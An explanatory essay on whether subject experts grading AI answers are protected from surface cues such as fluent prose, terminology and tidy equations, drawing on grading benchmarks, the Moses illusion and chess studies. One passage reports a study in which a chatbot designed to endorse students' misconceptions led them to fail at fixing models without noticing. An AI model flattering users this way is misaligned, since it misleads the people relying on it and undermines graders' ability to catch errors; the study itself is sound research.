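# Does domain expertise protect graders of AI answers from surface cues, or change which cues fool them?

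## What graders judge, and what counts as expertise

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pay people called graders to judge whether the models' answers are correct or how good they are. A grader can check an arithmetic answer against a key, but a treatment plan or a mathematical proof usually comes without one, so the grader has to judge it by reading it. Fluent wording, technical terms and a professional layout can then make a wrong answer look right. The obvious remedy is to hire graders who know the subject, but it is less clear whether their knowledge protects them from these features or only changes which ones fool them.

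In an invented example, someone asks a chatbot how much enoxaparin, an injectable drug that prevents blood clots, to give a woman with badly failing kidneys who is having abdominal surgery. The reply is calm and well organised. It explains why clots form after an operation, recommends 40 mg under the skin once a day, and ends with a line about watching for bleeding. The usual dose for abdominal surgery is 40 mg, according to the prescribing information in PrescriberPoint's *Get your patient on Enoxaparin Sodium*. But the label dose is 30 mg for patients whose creatinine clearance (a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood) is below 30 mL a minute, as NDClist's *Enoxaparin Sodium Injection* shows, so the chatbot's dose is a third too high.

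A layperson has nothing to check the number against and can judge only by how the answer reads. A general physician may have seen 40 mg on many charts and could accept the answer because the number is familiar. A pharmacologist should consider kidney function first and reject the answer. But if the chatbot had added a clearance calculation containing an error, the equations might have put the layperson off and reassured the pharmacologist.

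### What developers do with expert grades

*This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes the work of Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford and now grades chatbot answers through Mercor, a company that supplies specialists to AI developers. She asks questions as either a patient or a doctor would, using cases from her own practice, and steps in when a reply is misleading, alarmist or unsafe. Mercor's graders consult other specialists in their field, write a list of criteria called a rubric, and score replies against it. The graded replies then go back into the model's training through reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that scored well.

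Mercor advertises AI training work for physicians at $110 to $250 an hour, against an average of $31 for AI trainers in general, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. By October 2026 recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). One reason to pay this much is that, as *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) points out, automated metrics and reward models (models that predict how a person would grade an answer) already do better than non-expert graders in many cases, so only the best human grades can improve them further. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) still lists finding capable experts among its key challenges, even though the project paid $250 an hour.

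Developers also use expert grades to test models. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company's network of more than 260 physicians has reviewed over 700,000 example responses. Researchers turn the physicians' feedback into rubrics and evaluation criteria, which they use to measure whether newer models are more accurate, safer and clearer. A grader who passes the 40 mg answer during testing makes the model look slightly better than it is, and a grader who passes it during training rewards the model for the mistake.

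A rubric that can score a test can also serve as a reward in training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes this use in medicine and science, with rubrics that language models wrote from reference answers because human-written ones are scarce. In *Autorubric* (2026), a small model trained on scores against expert-curated criteria improved most on style, phrasing and format, while some factual criteria stayed unresolved. The gains in format may be real improvements, because the prompts came from a test of following instructions, where getting the format right is part of the task.

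Expert grades also set the standard for automated graders. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, OpenAI's collection of work tasks from 44 occupations, trained a model to compare pieces of work as industry professionals would. It agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which they agreed with each other. Some automated graders match experts less well. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, had mathematicians and several models grade the same university-level proofs. The most lenient model passed 90.2% of them, compared with a human pass rate of 67.7%. An automated grader that matched experts more closely would be an improvement, but it could also copy their weaknesses.

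### Cues that are useful and still mislead

A surface cue is a feature of an answer that sways a grader but does not make the answer correct. Which features count as surface cues depends on the task. GDPval's graders weighed structure, style and format along with correctness. They were right to do so for a slide deck, but the layout of an answer about dosing does not affect whether the dose is safe.

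In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) collected dosing answers from free chatbots in the summer of 2025. One case concerned a two-year-old weighing 10 kg, on a machine doing the work of her kidneys. In one run, Claude correctly calculated how fast the machine would filter her blood, set out equations for how her body would handle the antibiotic meropenem, and then recommended 320 to 400 mg a day without showing how it got there. The consensus in the literature works out to 800 to 1,200 mg for a child of that weight. Claude also misstated the hourly rate by a factor of ten. The investigators warn that a hurried reader could find the equations quite convincing.

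Across the whole study the equations were a poor guide. ChatGPT used them in 15 of its 18 answers, and the investigators judged them appropriate every time, yet its doses matched the literature only 50% of the time. OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians, never used them and matched 94% of the time. (Three cases and six chatbots is a small sample, and the yardstick was the investigators' own reading of the literature.)

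Graders can still reasonably use cues. People who misuse a field's terms usually don't know the field, so correct terminology is fair evidence of competence. Suppose that 80 of 100 dosing answers are right and 20 are wrong, and that 72 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones use pharmacological terms correctly. An answer that uses the terms correctly then has about an 86% chance of being right (72 of 84), compared with 50% (8 of 16) for one that doesn't. The cue is useful, but a grader who relied on it alone would still pass 12 of the 20 wrong answers.

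### Counting both kinds of mistake

The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that a grader rejects. Passing a wrong answer as correct is a false acceptance, and its rate is one minus the catch rate. Rejecting a correct answer is a false rejection. Here are four imaginary graders with the same 100 answers:

| Grader | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | Wrong answers passed (of 20) | Right answers rejected (of 80) | Catch rate | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
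|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by terminology alone | 8 | 12 | 8 | 40% | 60% | 10% |
| Works out the dose | 16 | 4 | 8 | 80% | 20% | 10% |
| Distrusts chatbots | 16 | 4 | 40 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Rejects everything | 20 | 0 | 80 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A grader who rejects every answer catches all the wrong ones but is useless. The grader who works out the dose and the grader who distrusts chatbots have the same catch rate, but 16 of the first grader's 24 rejections are correct, compared with 16 of the second's 56. Graders can differ in discrimination, which is how well they tell wrong answers from right ones, and in their acceptance threshold, which is how sound an answer must seem before they pass it. Signal detection theory has a formula for each. A study that shows people only wrong answers cannot separate discrimination from the acceptance threshold.

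In *Don't overthink it*, a study of people looking for errors in diagrams of business processes, the higher-performing experts found errors no more often than the weaker ones, but they did better on diagrams that contained no errors. A test with only faulty diagrams would have missed this difference. For *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, Kücking, Hübner and Busch (2025) asked 481 healthcare professionals whether photographs of chronic wounds showed maceration, skin that has gone soft from long contact with fluid. Those with a relevant qualification spotted it in 82.2% of the wounds that had it, against 70.5% for the rest, and correctly ruled it out in 88.3% of the wounds that did not, against 76.9%. Because they did better on both, a greater tendency to report maceration cannot explain their advantage.

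### Four meanings of "expert"

Studies call people experts on the strength of tested knowledge, credentials, years of practice or self-rating. These are different things.

Tested knowledge, meaning how well a person answers questions in the subject that have known answers, is the most direct measure of expertise. It is also the hardest to collect, since someone has to write the test. Credentials are easier to collect, but people with the same credential can differ widely in experience. The 135 physicians behind *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of medical answers in Chinese, included 80 residents, who are doctors still in specialist training, and one chief physician.

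Years of practice and credentials often go together. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) comes close to the enoxaparin example. Three graders compared answers from ChatGPT 3.5 and from physicians to 70 real questions about drugs, without knowing which was which. The "beginner" was a resident with one year of experience, the "advanced" grader a resident with four, and the "expert" a clinical pharmacologist with 23. All three rated the physicians' information higher. The four-year resident saw no significant difference in language quality but still marked ChatGPT down on content, so fluent wording did not determine that rating. But with only one person at each level, and the most experienced one in a different speciality, the comparison cannot separate the effect of years of practice from that of training or temperament. The model also dates from 2023,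 and its errors may have been easier to spot than those of later models.

Self-rating means asking people how expert they are. A typical item, from a scale in *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise*, is "I have expert knowledge in my job domain", with seven options from strongly disagree to strongly agree. People can overstate their expertise, and some even claim to know terms that do not exist, which is called overclaiming.

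The four do not always agree. In the wound study, years of experience made no detectable difference to accuracy once Kücking and colleagues accounted for qualification, confidence and the other characteristics they had recorded. Before that adjustment, accuracy was 80.4% among people with more than five years of work experience and 73.1% among the others. A qualification in dermatology or certified wound care was associated with accuracy about 8 percentage points higher, but being a doctor or a nurse was not enough. Each step on a ten-point scale of confidence in spotting maceration was associated with an increase of about 1.5 percentage points.

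*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) found that colleagues' ratings of an expert did not reliably predict how accurate that expert would be. In six workshops, 123 specialists in medicine, ecology and related fields rated how well they and their colleagues would do on factual questions in their area. Self-ratings and colleagues' ratings agreed closely (a correlation of 0.85), sometimes after introductions of about a minute, and colleagues' ratings tended to rise with years of experience. The data are too limited to show that the ratings had no predictive value, because the groups had only 13 to 25 members and answered at most ten questions. In the final round, higher-rated people tended to be more accurate in five of the six workshops, though only very slightly in one of them.

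A finding that "expertise had no effect" may depend on how the researchers measured expertise. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, for instance, years in practice had little effect on how psychiatrists rated correct and incorrect output from a decision-support tool. Tested expertise (knowledge shown by a test, relevant training or a record of performance) and self-rated expertise (how much a person believes they know) might each have given a different result.

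### Three tasks that look alike

In GDPval and QEDBench, graders judge a finished piece of work, often with plenty of time. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues used professionals who spent over an hour on the average comparison. These graders did not know who had produced which version, although OpenAI's em dashes and Claude's frequent use of the first person may have given some away. For QEDBench, Gonzalez and colleagues gave each proof to two graders, who published in its field where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

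A doctor who reads a scan with a machine's diagnosis on the screen has a different task from a grader. She has to reach her own decision, and the suggestion can pull her towards it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion against evidence the person has or could get. A single study can mix the two tasks. In *sudo L7* (2026), a test of coding agents, software engineers graded attempts at programming tasks to provide a standard for model graders. The models agreed with the reference engineer on 85–86% of criteria, and a second engineer agreed with the reference engineer on 85%. But wherever the model graders were unanimous, both engineers saw that verdict before giving their own, so some of the agreement may be deference to the models.

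Finding planted errors is a different task. Researchers know where the errors are, so they can easily compute the catch rate, but it is less useful for learning what people do once they notice an error. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which were deliberately wrong. They caught 29% of the errors when the planted rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four, but they still rarely changed their own ratings.

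In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists graded AI answers about papers they had written themselves, which is about as much expertise as a grader can have. One answer described the testing of a microphone array. The AI system's developer marked it as lacking detail, while the scientist saw that it left out the main early test and got the chronology wrong. Yet a list of known error types appeared to help ten other scientists notice invented content and faulty citations that they had overlooked in answers about their own work.

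One view is that knowledge protects graders, because someone who knows the right dose, or can work it out, doesn't need to judge an answer by how it sounds. Another is that knowledge changes which cues mislead graders, so a pharmacologist who ignores fluent prose may still trust a tidy equation. A third is that time and checking matter more than knowledge. If so, a general physician who looks up the label will grade better than a pharmacologist who glances at the answer between patients.

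## The view that knowledge protects graders

Graders rely on surface cues when they can't judge correctness directly. A pharmacologist who has checked the enoxaparin dose in an answer doesn't need the answer's calm tone to judge whether the dose is right. People who hold this view therefore expect specialists to find what Martin-Boyle and colleagues call "subtle but critical errors that non-experts would miss".

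### Three ways to expose an error

The simplest way for an expert to catch a wrong answer is to remember a fact that contradicts it. The pharmacologist remembers that patients with failing kidneys need a lower dose, so 40 mg must be wrong however confident the answer sounds. One of the scientists in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study caught an error about diffractive optics in the same way. The AI system wrote that these devices work through processes such as reflection, refraction and absorption. The terms were real and the answer sounded sophisticated, but the scientist knew that diffractive optics work by diffraction.

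A grader can also work a step out again. Suppose the woman in the enoxaparin example is 78, weighs 60 kg and has 2.2 mg of creatinine per decilitre of blood. The usual formula for a woman's creatinine clearance (Cockcroft–Gault) is:

clearance = 0.85 × (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine)

This gives about 20 mL a minute. If the chatbot showed the right formula but entered the creatinine as 1.2, it would get about 37, which is above the label's cut-off of 30 and seems to justify 40 mg. The equation makes the answer look careful, but a grader who redoes the calculation doesn't have to rely on that impression.

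A knowledgeable grader can also notice that something is missing. The chatbot's original reply never mentioned the kidneys, which a pharmacologist would expect in any answer about this drug. Length and detail can't reassure a grader who knows what the answer should contain. In Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study, the AI system answered a question about a method's limitations by discussing its complexity and how much computation it needs. It left out the main limitation, that the number of combinations of data grows exponentially. The answer contained no false statement for a reader who didn't know the paper to look up.

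The protection depends on how accurately graders can check answers themselves. In the earlier example of 100 dosing answers, those with correct terminology had an 86% chance of being right, and those with incorrect terminology had a 50% chance. Suppose a grader's check catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 10% of right ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to terminology. An answer that fails the check still has a 43% chance of being right if its terminology is correct, against 11% if it isn't, so a sensible grader would still pay attention to the wording. If the check instead catches 99% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 1% of right ones, the two chances fall to 6% and 1%, and the wording hardly matters. The argument is therefore strong for graders who know the material thoroughly and much weaker for those who know it only partly.

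### What physicists see in a problem

Research on physics problems suggests how knowledge might protect graders. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, gave 24 textbook problems to eight PhD students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. They asked both groups to sort the problems by how they would solve them, without pencil and paper. The undergraduates grouped problems that looked alike, such as those with blocks on inclined planes. The PhD students grouped problems that needed the same law, such as conservation of energy or Newton's second law, even when the problems looked quite different. Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average, but the PhD students took longer over the first sort, about 45 seconds a problem compared with 30.

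Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems, varying the objects and the underlying laws separately. Two of these used the language of energy but depended mainly on conservation of momentum. A novice who had taken one mechanics course classified both under "Conservation of Energy", much as a grader might trust an answer because it uses technical terms. A physics professor, who had already spent time thinking about how to solve the problems, recognised both as momentum problems. A graduate student got one right and classified the other under energy, although that problem does need an energy calculation as a second step.

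Chi and colleagues asked eight novices and eight experts, who were graduate students, to circle the words that helped them judge a physics problem's difficulty. The two groups chose largely the same words, but the experts inferred more from them. For example, they described a problem as having "no external forces" where novices mentioned friction or gravity. The experts also knew when a principle applies. One said to use conservation of mechanical energy if the plane is smooth, and otherwise to include the work done by friction. A grader who knows this has a good chance of noticing when an answer leaves out friction on a rough slope.

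Another physicist usually suggested a law after reading about a fifth of the problem, then read on for features that would confirm it or rule it out. Experts may notice gaps this way, since they already know what the law requires.

*Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems* (Wolf, 2012) credits the 1981 work with establishing the contrast between surface features and deep structure, and with prompting many follow-up studies. The contrast may be less clear than later accounts suggest. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh asked students in three classes to sort problems, including some from the original study, and reported findings that contrast with the earlier ones. Some of Chi and colleagues' later results also rest on only one or two people at each skill level. Their participants sorted problems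 rather than graded answers, so the work supports the proposed mechanism more than any claim about how often graders catch errors.

### A meaningless equation

*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) used a task closer to grading. Eriksson recruited 200 American adults online who said they had a postgraduate degree and experience reading research reports. Each read two real abstracts, one about food-sharing among foragers and one about the job prospects of former prisoners, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Eriksson added a sentence to one abstract, chosen at random. The sentence presented a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither original abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else the symbols could stand for.

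He then subtracted each person's rating of the untouched abstract from their rating of the altered one:

| Field of postgraduate degree | People | Average gain from the equation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| Everyone | 200 | 4.7 |

The gain was statistically significant in the humanities and social science group and in the "other" group. The medical group is too small to support a firm conclusion. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the spread Eriksson reports, runs from about −6 to 12 points, which is consistent with no effect or with a larger one than among the humanities and social science graduates.

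The equation impressed people who had read more than 100 research papers at least as much as those who had read between 10 and 100. This fits the view that graders are protected by knowledge of the subject rather than general experience. But Eriksson did not test whether training in mathematics made the difference, and people who choose science degrees may also differ from other graduates in ways besides their training.

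The equation didn't impress the mathematics and science graduates, but it hardly lowered their average rating of the abstract either, even though Eriksson argues that unintelligible content should count against a piece of research. The graduates may have noticed that the equation was nonsense and decided that one stray sentence didn't matter, or they may have skipped over it, so their ratings don't show that they caught the error.

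In 2008 Weisberg and colleagues found that adding irrelevant neuroscience to bad explanations in psychology made them more satisfying to novices and to students taking a cognitive neuroscience class, but not to neuroscience experts. In *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) tested the effect again on 430 people at six levels of expertise, from no high school diploma to academic posts in neuroscience and related fields.

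Väth and colleagues had people with different levels of expertise rate good and bad explanations of findings. One finding was that knowing a fact leads people to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view, and the bad one merely restated the finding. Some participants also saw a sentence about brain scans and the frontal lobe that explained nothing. Across the items, the irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise, as the protection view predicts. The researchers had also predicted that experts would separate good explanations from bad ones more sharply, but they found no statistically significant evidence of this. People at every level of expertise rated the good explanations higher, by a surprisingly small margin.

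Knowledge seems to weaken the pull of an irrelevant equation or brain scan. It is less clear from these two experiments whether knowledge also makes people better at telling good content from bad, but neither experiment gave people a factual error that only an expert could recognise.

### Specialists against skilled outsiders

Questions with known answers test the view more directly. For *GPQA* (2023), Rein, Hou and colleagues had specialists write difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They gave the questions to other specialists in the same field and to skilled people from other fields. The specialists got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they later recognised. The outsiders could use the web freely and spent over half an hour per question on average, but they got only 34% right. Guessing among the four options would have given 25%.

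Answering a multiple-choice question means rejecting three wrong options, so it resembles grading more than sorting physics problems does. The outsiders did little better than chance, even with plenty of time and a search engine. But some of the gap between specialists and outsiders comes from the design, since Rein and colleagues paid question writers bonuses when specialists answered correctly and outsiders did not. The result shows that knowledge makes a very large difference on some questions, but not how common those questions are in a grader's ordinary work.

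GPQA is now mostly outdated as a test of AI. The best GPT-4 system in the original study scored 39%, but by the end of 2025 the leading models were scoring above 90% on Diamond, a filtered set of 198 questions, which leaves little room to tell strong models apart. The comparison between the two groups of people is still valid, but specialists grading these models may now be checking answers to questions they would have got wrong themselves.

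### Experts and novices with AI answers

The ten scientists who tested Martin-Boyle and colleagues' list of error types had 10 to 45 years of research experience. Each wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers and thought aloud while reading the AI system's answers for the first time. Before they saw the list, all ten had found places where the system misinterpreted a paper, and eight had noticed that it missed a paper's main point.

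They did much worse on citations. Only one of the ten set out to check them, although the system often invented bibliographic details. Another came across a faulty citation by chance because it got the scientist's own name wrong. Both results fit the protection view, since scientists know what their papers argue and how to spell their own names, but most would have to look up a journal's page numbers.

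The study doesn't show how much of this success was due to knowledge. The scientists consulted their papers, and without a complete count of the errors, their catch rate can't be calculated. The answers came from Mixtral, a small open model, whose mistakes may be easier to spot than those of stronger systems. In an earlier phase, the system's developer and the two experts who had written the questions labelled errors in 68 answers. Of the 49 kinds of label, both sides used 20, the developer alone used 14 and the experts alone used 15. This suggests that the two sides looked for different things, but the developer was a specialist in language processing, not a novice.

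Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, studied people with little expertise. They asked 24 undergraduates with a basic knowledge of machine learning to repair two models, each with four planted errors. The students worked on one with a chatbot that tended to endorse their mistaken ideas, and on the other with a chatbot that tended to correct them. On a scale where 0% meant no improvement and 100% meant a model with all the errors fixed, the students averaged 49% with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one.

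Most of the students didn't notice the problem. Half saw no difference between the chatbots, and another five attributed the difference to something else, such as tone or formatting. They rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable. One student got stuck with code that the agreeable chatbot had written to support a mistaken idea, and said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot". Another said that wrong information is easy to identify if you are "well-versed in the field".

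It is plausible, as the protection view implies, that these students knew too little to check the advice and took its agreement with their own ideas as evidence, but the experiment can't confirm this. Familiarity with machine learning did not predict which students noticed the agreeable chatbot's behaviour, perhaps because the students were so similar. All were undergraduates at one university, and most had taken the same introductory course. The agreeable chatbot also gave less accurate answers to questions that contained a misconception, so the poor results can't be attributed to its agreeableness alone. Bo and colleagues also encouraged the students to begin with their own theories, which gave the chatbot more misconceptions to endorse than it might encounter in ordinary use.

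A little knowledge could also lead a student to reject good advice. One student was sure that a model with only six features could not be overfitting, which means learning the quirks of its training data instead of general patterns. The correcting chatbot rightly said that the model was overfitting, but the student ignored it and later gave it a low rating for reliability.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues show that experts can use their knowledge to find errors, and Bo and colleagues show that novices can follow bad advice without realising it. But neither study had experts and novices judge the same answers, and neither tested whether experts would have resisted the agreeable chatbot.

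### Where the advantage should be largest

If knowledge protects graders by letting them check the content, experts should have their largest advantage on content they can check without looking anything up. A pharmacologist should do far better than a layperson at judging whether a dose suits a patient with failing kidneys, but only a little better at judging whether a cited trial exists, because both of them would have to look it up. Her advantage in spotting an invented drug name should fall in between, since she might recognise that it doesn't belong to any class of drug she knows, or might assume that the drug is new.

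The prediction is only useful if researchers establish in advance what the graders can check. Otherwise a defender of the view could explain away any failure by saying the expert must not have known the material. In a fair test, researchers would first ask graders a plain question about the relevant fact, then see whether those who knew it still passed an answer that got it wrong. If they often did so when the answer had the right terminology or a tidy equation, knowing the fact would not have been enough to protect them.

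## The view that knowledge changes which cues mislead

Psychologists have run something close to that test since 1981, when Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many answered "two", although they knew the story was about Noah. Psychologists now call this mistake the Moses illusion. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that Erickson and Mattson's participants made the mistake 52.3% of the time across four such questions, even though they had been warned that some questions might be faulty.

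People who think that knowledge changes which cues mislead graders argue that experts read quickly by matching a text to patterns they already know, so they can miss an error that fits a pattern. A familiar dose, such as 40 mg of enoxaparin, may falsely reassure a physician in this way, but it can't reassure a layperson, because the number means nothing to them.

### How a wrong name gets through

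The best-supported explanation of the illusion is partial matching, which Song and Schwarz (2008) describe in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* as a process with two passes. The reader first compares the question with what they remember about the topic. The animals and the ark remind them of the flood story, and Moses roughly fits it because, like Noah, he is an Old Testament figure who received commands from God involving water. The reader makes a second, careful pass only if something looks out of place. Moses doesn't, so the reader answers "two" without ever comparing the names. The illusion disappears when experimenters put Nixon's name in the question, because he is obviously out of place in the story.

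The enoxaparin answer could get past a grader in the same way. The drug, the operation and the usual dose belong together, and a patient with failing kidneys doesn't seem odd on a surgical ward. A dose of 400 mg would stand out, as Nixon does in the ark question. Language models learn to produce likely wording, so their mistakes may well be plausible ones like Moses more often than obvious ones like Nixon.

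*Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) reports evidence against three other explanations for why people miss mistakes in questions. One is that people notice the mistake and politely answer the question they think the experimenter meant. Ignoring a mistake should then take an extra step, but people told to ignore mistakes were faster and more accurate than people told to report them. Another is that readers skip the wrong name, but if anything they spend longer on it when they miss the mistake. The third is that people can't bring the right fact to mind. When participants studied the relevant facts beforehand, they answered more questions correctly and more quickly, but they caught no more of the mistakes.

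The result about studying fits poorly with the protection view, because it suggests that people can have a fact fresh in memory and still not use it to check what they are reading. In a separate check, Speckmann and Unkelbach excluded the questions whose underlying facts people didn't know, and the illusion fell only from 54% to 52%.

### Looking harder

Highlighting the error helps only a little. When Kamas and colleagues printed the critical word in capitals, as in MOSES, people still missed the mistake 25% of the time, compared with 34% without the capitals. The capitals also made people more likely to reject sound questions. Part of the gain therefore came from people being readier to reject any question, although they also became somewhat better at telling faulty questions from sound ones.

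In another experiment by Kamas and colleagues, some participants only had to say whether each question contained a mistake, which is close to what a grader does. They missed 38% of the mistakes about facts they knew, while people who also had to answer the questions missed 37%. The researchers were wary of comparing these figures because the tasks allowed different responses. But a measure that accounts for false alarms also showed no significant difference in how well people told questions with mistakes from those without.

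When Speckmann and Unkelbach let people win or lose money on their answers, the illusion shrank only slightly. A high hourly rate may bring better-qualified graders, but this result gives little reason to think that higher pay makes the same grader read more accurately.

The experiments may overstate how often graders would err, because graders usually judge statements, not trick questions. When Erickson and Mattson asked people whether it was true or false that Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark, the error rate fell to 26.5%. They had also moved the name to the front of the sentence, so the change in format may not explain the whole drop.

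Fluent presentation seems to make people more likely to miss errors. Song and Schwarz gave 32 undergraduates the Moses question in either a clear font or a hard-to-read one. With the clear font, 15 of 17 answered "two", compared with 8 of 15 with the hard-to-read font. But the hard-to-read font also reduced correct answers to an ordinary question about Switzerland by exactly the same amount. In a second experiment, with 60 students and a question that put Joshua inside the whale instead of Jonah, the clear font again produced more mistaken answers (14 of 30 against 7 of 30). The groups were small, and a clear font is only a rough proxy for good prose. Still, if ease of reading makes material feel familiar, a chatbot's fluent wording could make graders less likely to begin the careful second pass.

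The two-pass account probably needs some revision. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) had people give a first answer under time pressure while doing a distracting task, then let them think for as long as they liked. Some people avoided the illusion in their first answer. Those who fell for it were less confident than they were on ordinary questions, even in their first answers. An expert might therefore catch an error immediately, which would support the protection view. The drop in confidence could also help a grader who treats a faint doubt as a reason to look something up.

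Accepting a rough match is usually sensible. Brashier and Marsh point out in *Judging Truth* that most of what people hear is true, and that ordinary speech is full of slips that listeners do well to overlook. But the habit persists when people know better. Repeating the claim that deer meat is called veal makes it seem more believable, even to people who know that the word is venison. A grader might see the same false claim in dozens of chatbot answers, and could start to find it more believable because it is familiar.

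According to the same review, rating the truth of claims on first reading kept repetition from making the false ones more believable later, but only for people who already had the relevant knowledge. Graders are supposed to judge truth from the start, so those who know the subject may be better protected than people reading for interest.

### Graduate students in and out of their field

Most of these experiments tested undergraduates on trivia. Experts should know their field much better than the average undergraduate knows Genesis, so expertise might remove the illusion. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, tested this with graduate students in biology and history. The students answered questions from both fields while watching for errors. Some questions contained a false assumption, such as "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" (they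 were searching for gold).

An article in The Conversation gives a similar example from biology, a question that asks how many atoms of oxygen water contains along with its two atoms of helium. Biology students were less likely than history students to answer questions like this, and the pattern reversed on the history questions. Each group served as novices in the other's field. If the biology students had simply been more careful, they would have done better on the history questions too.

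Expertise also made the students less likely to repeat the errors later, but it did not eliminate the illusion, even when Cantor and Marsh bolded and underlined the errors. The students are unlikely to have missed the marked words, and a biology graduate student has no real doubt about hydrogen. Cantor and Marsh conclude that even experts sometimes judge by a shortcut instead of retrieving what they know.

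This supports much of the protection view. People who knew the subject did better than people who didn't on the same errors, and nothing in the result suggests that biologists were drawn to a biological cue that historians ignored. But the view also assumes that a grader who knows a fact will use it, and that assumption doesn't hold. The pharmacologist who would say "30 mg" if someone asked her about failing kidneys might still pass an answer that says 40.

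Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, found that people who overlooked errors were more likely to give them as answers to later questions, and that people caught errors more often when errors were common. If graders behave the same way, they could miss a larger share of errors as models improve and errors become rarer.

### Missing some errors and missing more than a novice would

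People often confuse two versions of this view. The weak version is that experts still miss some errors that their knowledge should let them catch. The strong version is that experts accept some kinds of errors more often than novices do. Cantor and Marsh's result supports the weak version but counts against the strong one for the errors they tested, since the experts did better than the novices.

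The strong claim can hold even if experts are better graders overall. Suppose 100 wrong answers include 80 whose errors look odd to anyone in the field and 20 whose errors look normal. A specialist might catch 72 of the odd ones and 6 of the normal-looking ones, while a layperson catches 24 and 8. The specialist catches 78 errors to the layperson's 32, but the layperson does better on the normal-looking ones, which a report of only the totals would not show. But the layperson's 8 out of 20 would mean little if they also rejected 40% of the correct answers that looked the same, since that is the same rate.

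If only the weak claim is true, an expert is still the best person to grade every kind of answer, and the remedy for missed errors is a second expert or a better checking procedure. If the strong claim is true, adding a novice or a specialist from another field would, for some answers, catch errors that a panel of experts would miss.

### A familiar move on the chessboard

In chess, knowing a familiar solution can keep players from finding a better one. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, gave strong players a position with two ways to win. One was a well-known sequence that ends in checkmate after five moves, and the other was less familiar but took only three. The players quickly saw the familiar win and said they were looking for something faster. Many didn't find it because, as their eye movements showed, they kept looking at the squares that mattered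 for the solution they already had. When the experimenters changed the position so that the familiar sequence no longer worked, players of similar strength could find the shorter win.

The players had the skill to find the better move, but a pattern they knew well kept them from using it. This goes further than the Moses illusion, where knowledge only fails to help, because a player who had never learned the five-move sequence would not have been distracted by it.

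Something similar could happen to a pharmacologist checking the clearance calculation that uses the wrong creatinine value. She recognises the formula, redoes the arithmetic with the numbers given, gets the chatbot's result and feels that she has checked the answer. Because the formula is familiar, she has focused on the arithmetic and overlooked the creatinine value.

Even so, the chess results mostly support the weak claim. *Inflexibility of Experts – Reality or Myth?*, a companion paper by Bilalić and colleagues from the same year, estimated that the familiar solution reduced experts to the level of players about three standard deviations weaker. That is a large loss, but the weaker players in that comparison didn't have the distraction. The same paper found that the familiar solution held stronger players back less, which is the opposite of what the strong claim would predict. The task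 also differs from grading, because the familiar solution did win the game. Players who chose it had settled for a good solution rather than accepted a false one.

### Research ideas that looked better on paper

Researchers who review AI-written research proposals are closer to graders of AI answers. In a 2024 study, Si and colleagues had specialists in language processing review ideas without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel on average. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then tested what happened when people carried the ideas out. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from either a human expert or a model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other specialists reviewed blind.

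The AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores on every main measure, including novelty, excitement and effectiveness. The AI ideas lost the lead they had held on paper, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

Some fall in the ratings is to be expected, because even experts can't be certain from a proposal whether an experiment will work. But that was also true of the human proposals, and their scores fell less. A plausible explanation is that the AI proposals had the features specialists associate with good research, such as an unusual combination of known methods, without as much of the substance that usually accompanies them. Other explanations are possible, since the finished papers also depended on the people who carried out the projects, and 43 projects is a small sample for comparing ideas that vary so widely.

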